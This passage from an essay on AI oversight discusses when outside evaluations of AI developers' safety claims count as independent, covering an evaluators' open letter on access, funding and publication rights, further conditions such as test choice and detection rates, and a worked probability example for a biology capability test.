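The public may be unable to judge the results even when a government is involved in the testing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised a federal evaluation framework that would keep its criteria, the companies it covers and its trusted partners secret. Under such a framework, researchers could not examine the reasoning behind an evaluation or judge the evaluators' competence. Governments have good reasons to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon, but those reasons apply less obviously to the evaluators' names.

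### Conditions for an independent check

On 18 September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all in a personal capacity. Several signatories work for organisations that might carry out embedded evaluations, but the letter's conditions would also restrict those organisations' business.

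It calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess, and for each company to use several evaluation organisations with different expertise. Evaluators would have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, and could speak privately with relevant employees. They would control what they publish, subject to limited and temporary redactions, and could speak directly to the company's board. They would also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and from losing their funding after an unfavourable finding.

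These conditions would make outside judgements more independent, but they would not ensure that the evidence is strong enough. The letter sets no minimum amount of time or compute and does not require evaluators to measure how often their tests miss a problem. An honest, well-funded team with a weak test could still report that it found nothing.

For outside work to count as an independent check on a particular claim, it would need to meet further conditions:

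- **Choice of test.** The evaluators choose the questions, methods and scoring. They may borrow the developer's harness, but they can change it if it does not suit the claim.
- **Relevant access.** They can examine the facts on which the claim depends. For a capability, this usually includes a version that does not refuse and permission to fine-tune it. For a claim about monitoring, it includes complete logs.
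- **Enough effort.** They have the time, compute and specialists to repeat failed tests and investigate surprising results. They also estimate their detection rate.
- **Freedom to report.** They can publish a finding, the limits of the test or a decision to draw no conclusion. The developer cannot make an unfavourable assessment disappear by withdrawing from it.
- **Timing.** They finish before the decision that depends on the claim, and repeat the relevant tests if the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

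How much effort is enough depends on which attackers the claim covers, because the evaluators have to outdo them. Few outside teams could outdo well-funded governments.

A specialist team could meet these conditions for one claim without auditing the whole company. For example, biologists could spend two months fine-tuning a model and testing its laboratory advice with their own questions. If their method had been measured to detect a dangerous ability in 95% of the models that have it, and there was a 30% chance beforehand that this model did, finding nothing would lower that chance to about 2%. That would be strong independent support for the developer's claim about biology, even if the team knew nothing about how well the company monitored its agents.
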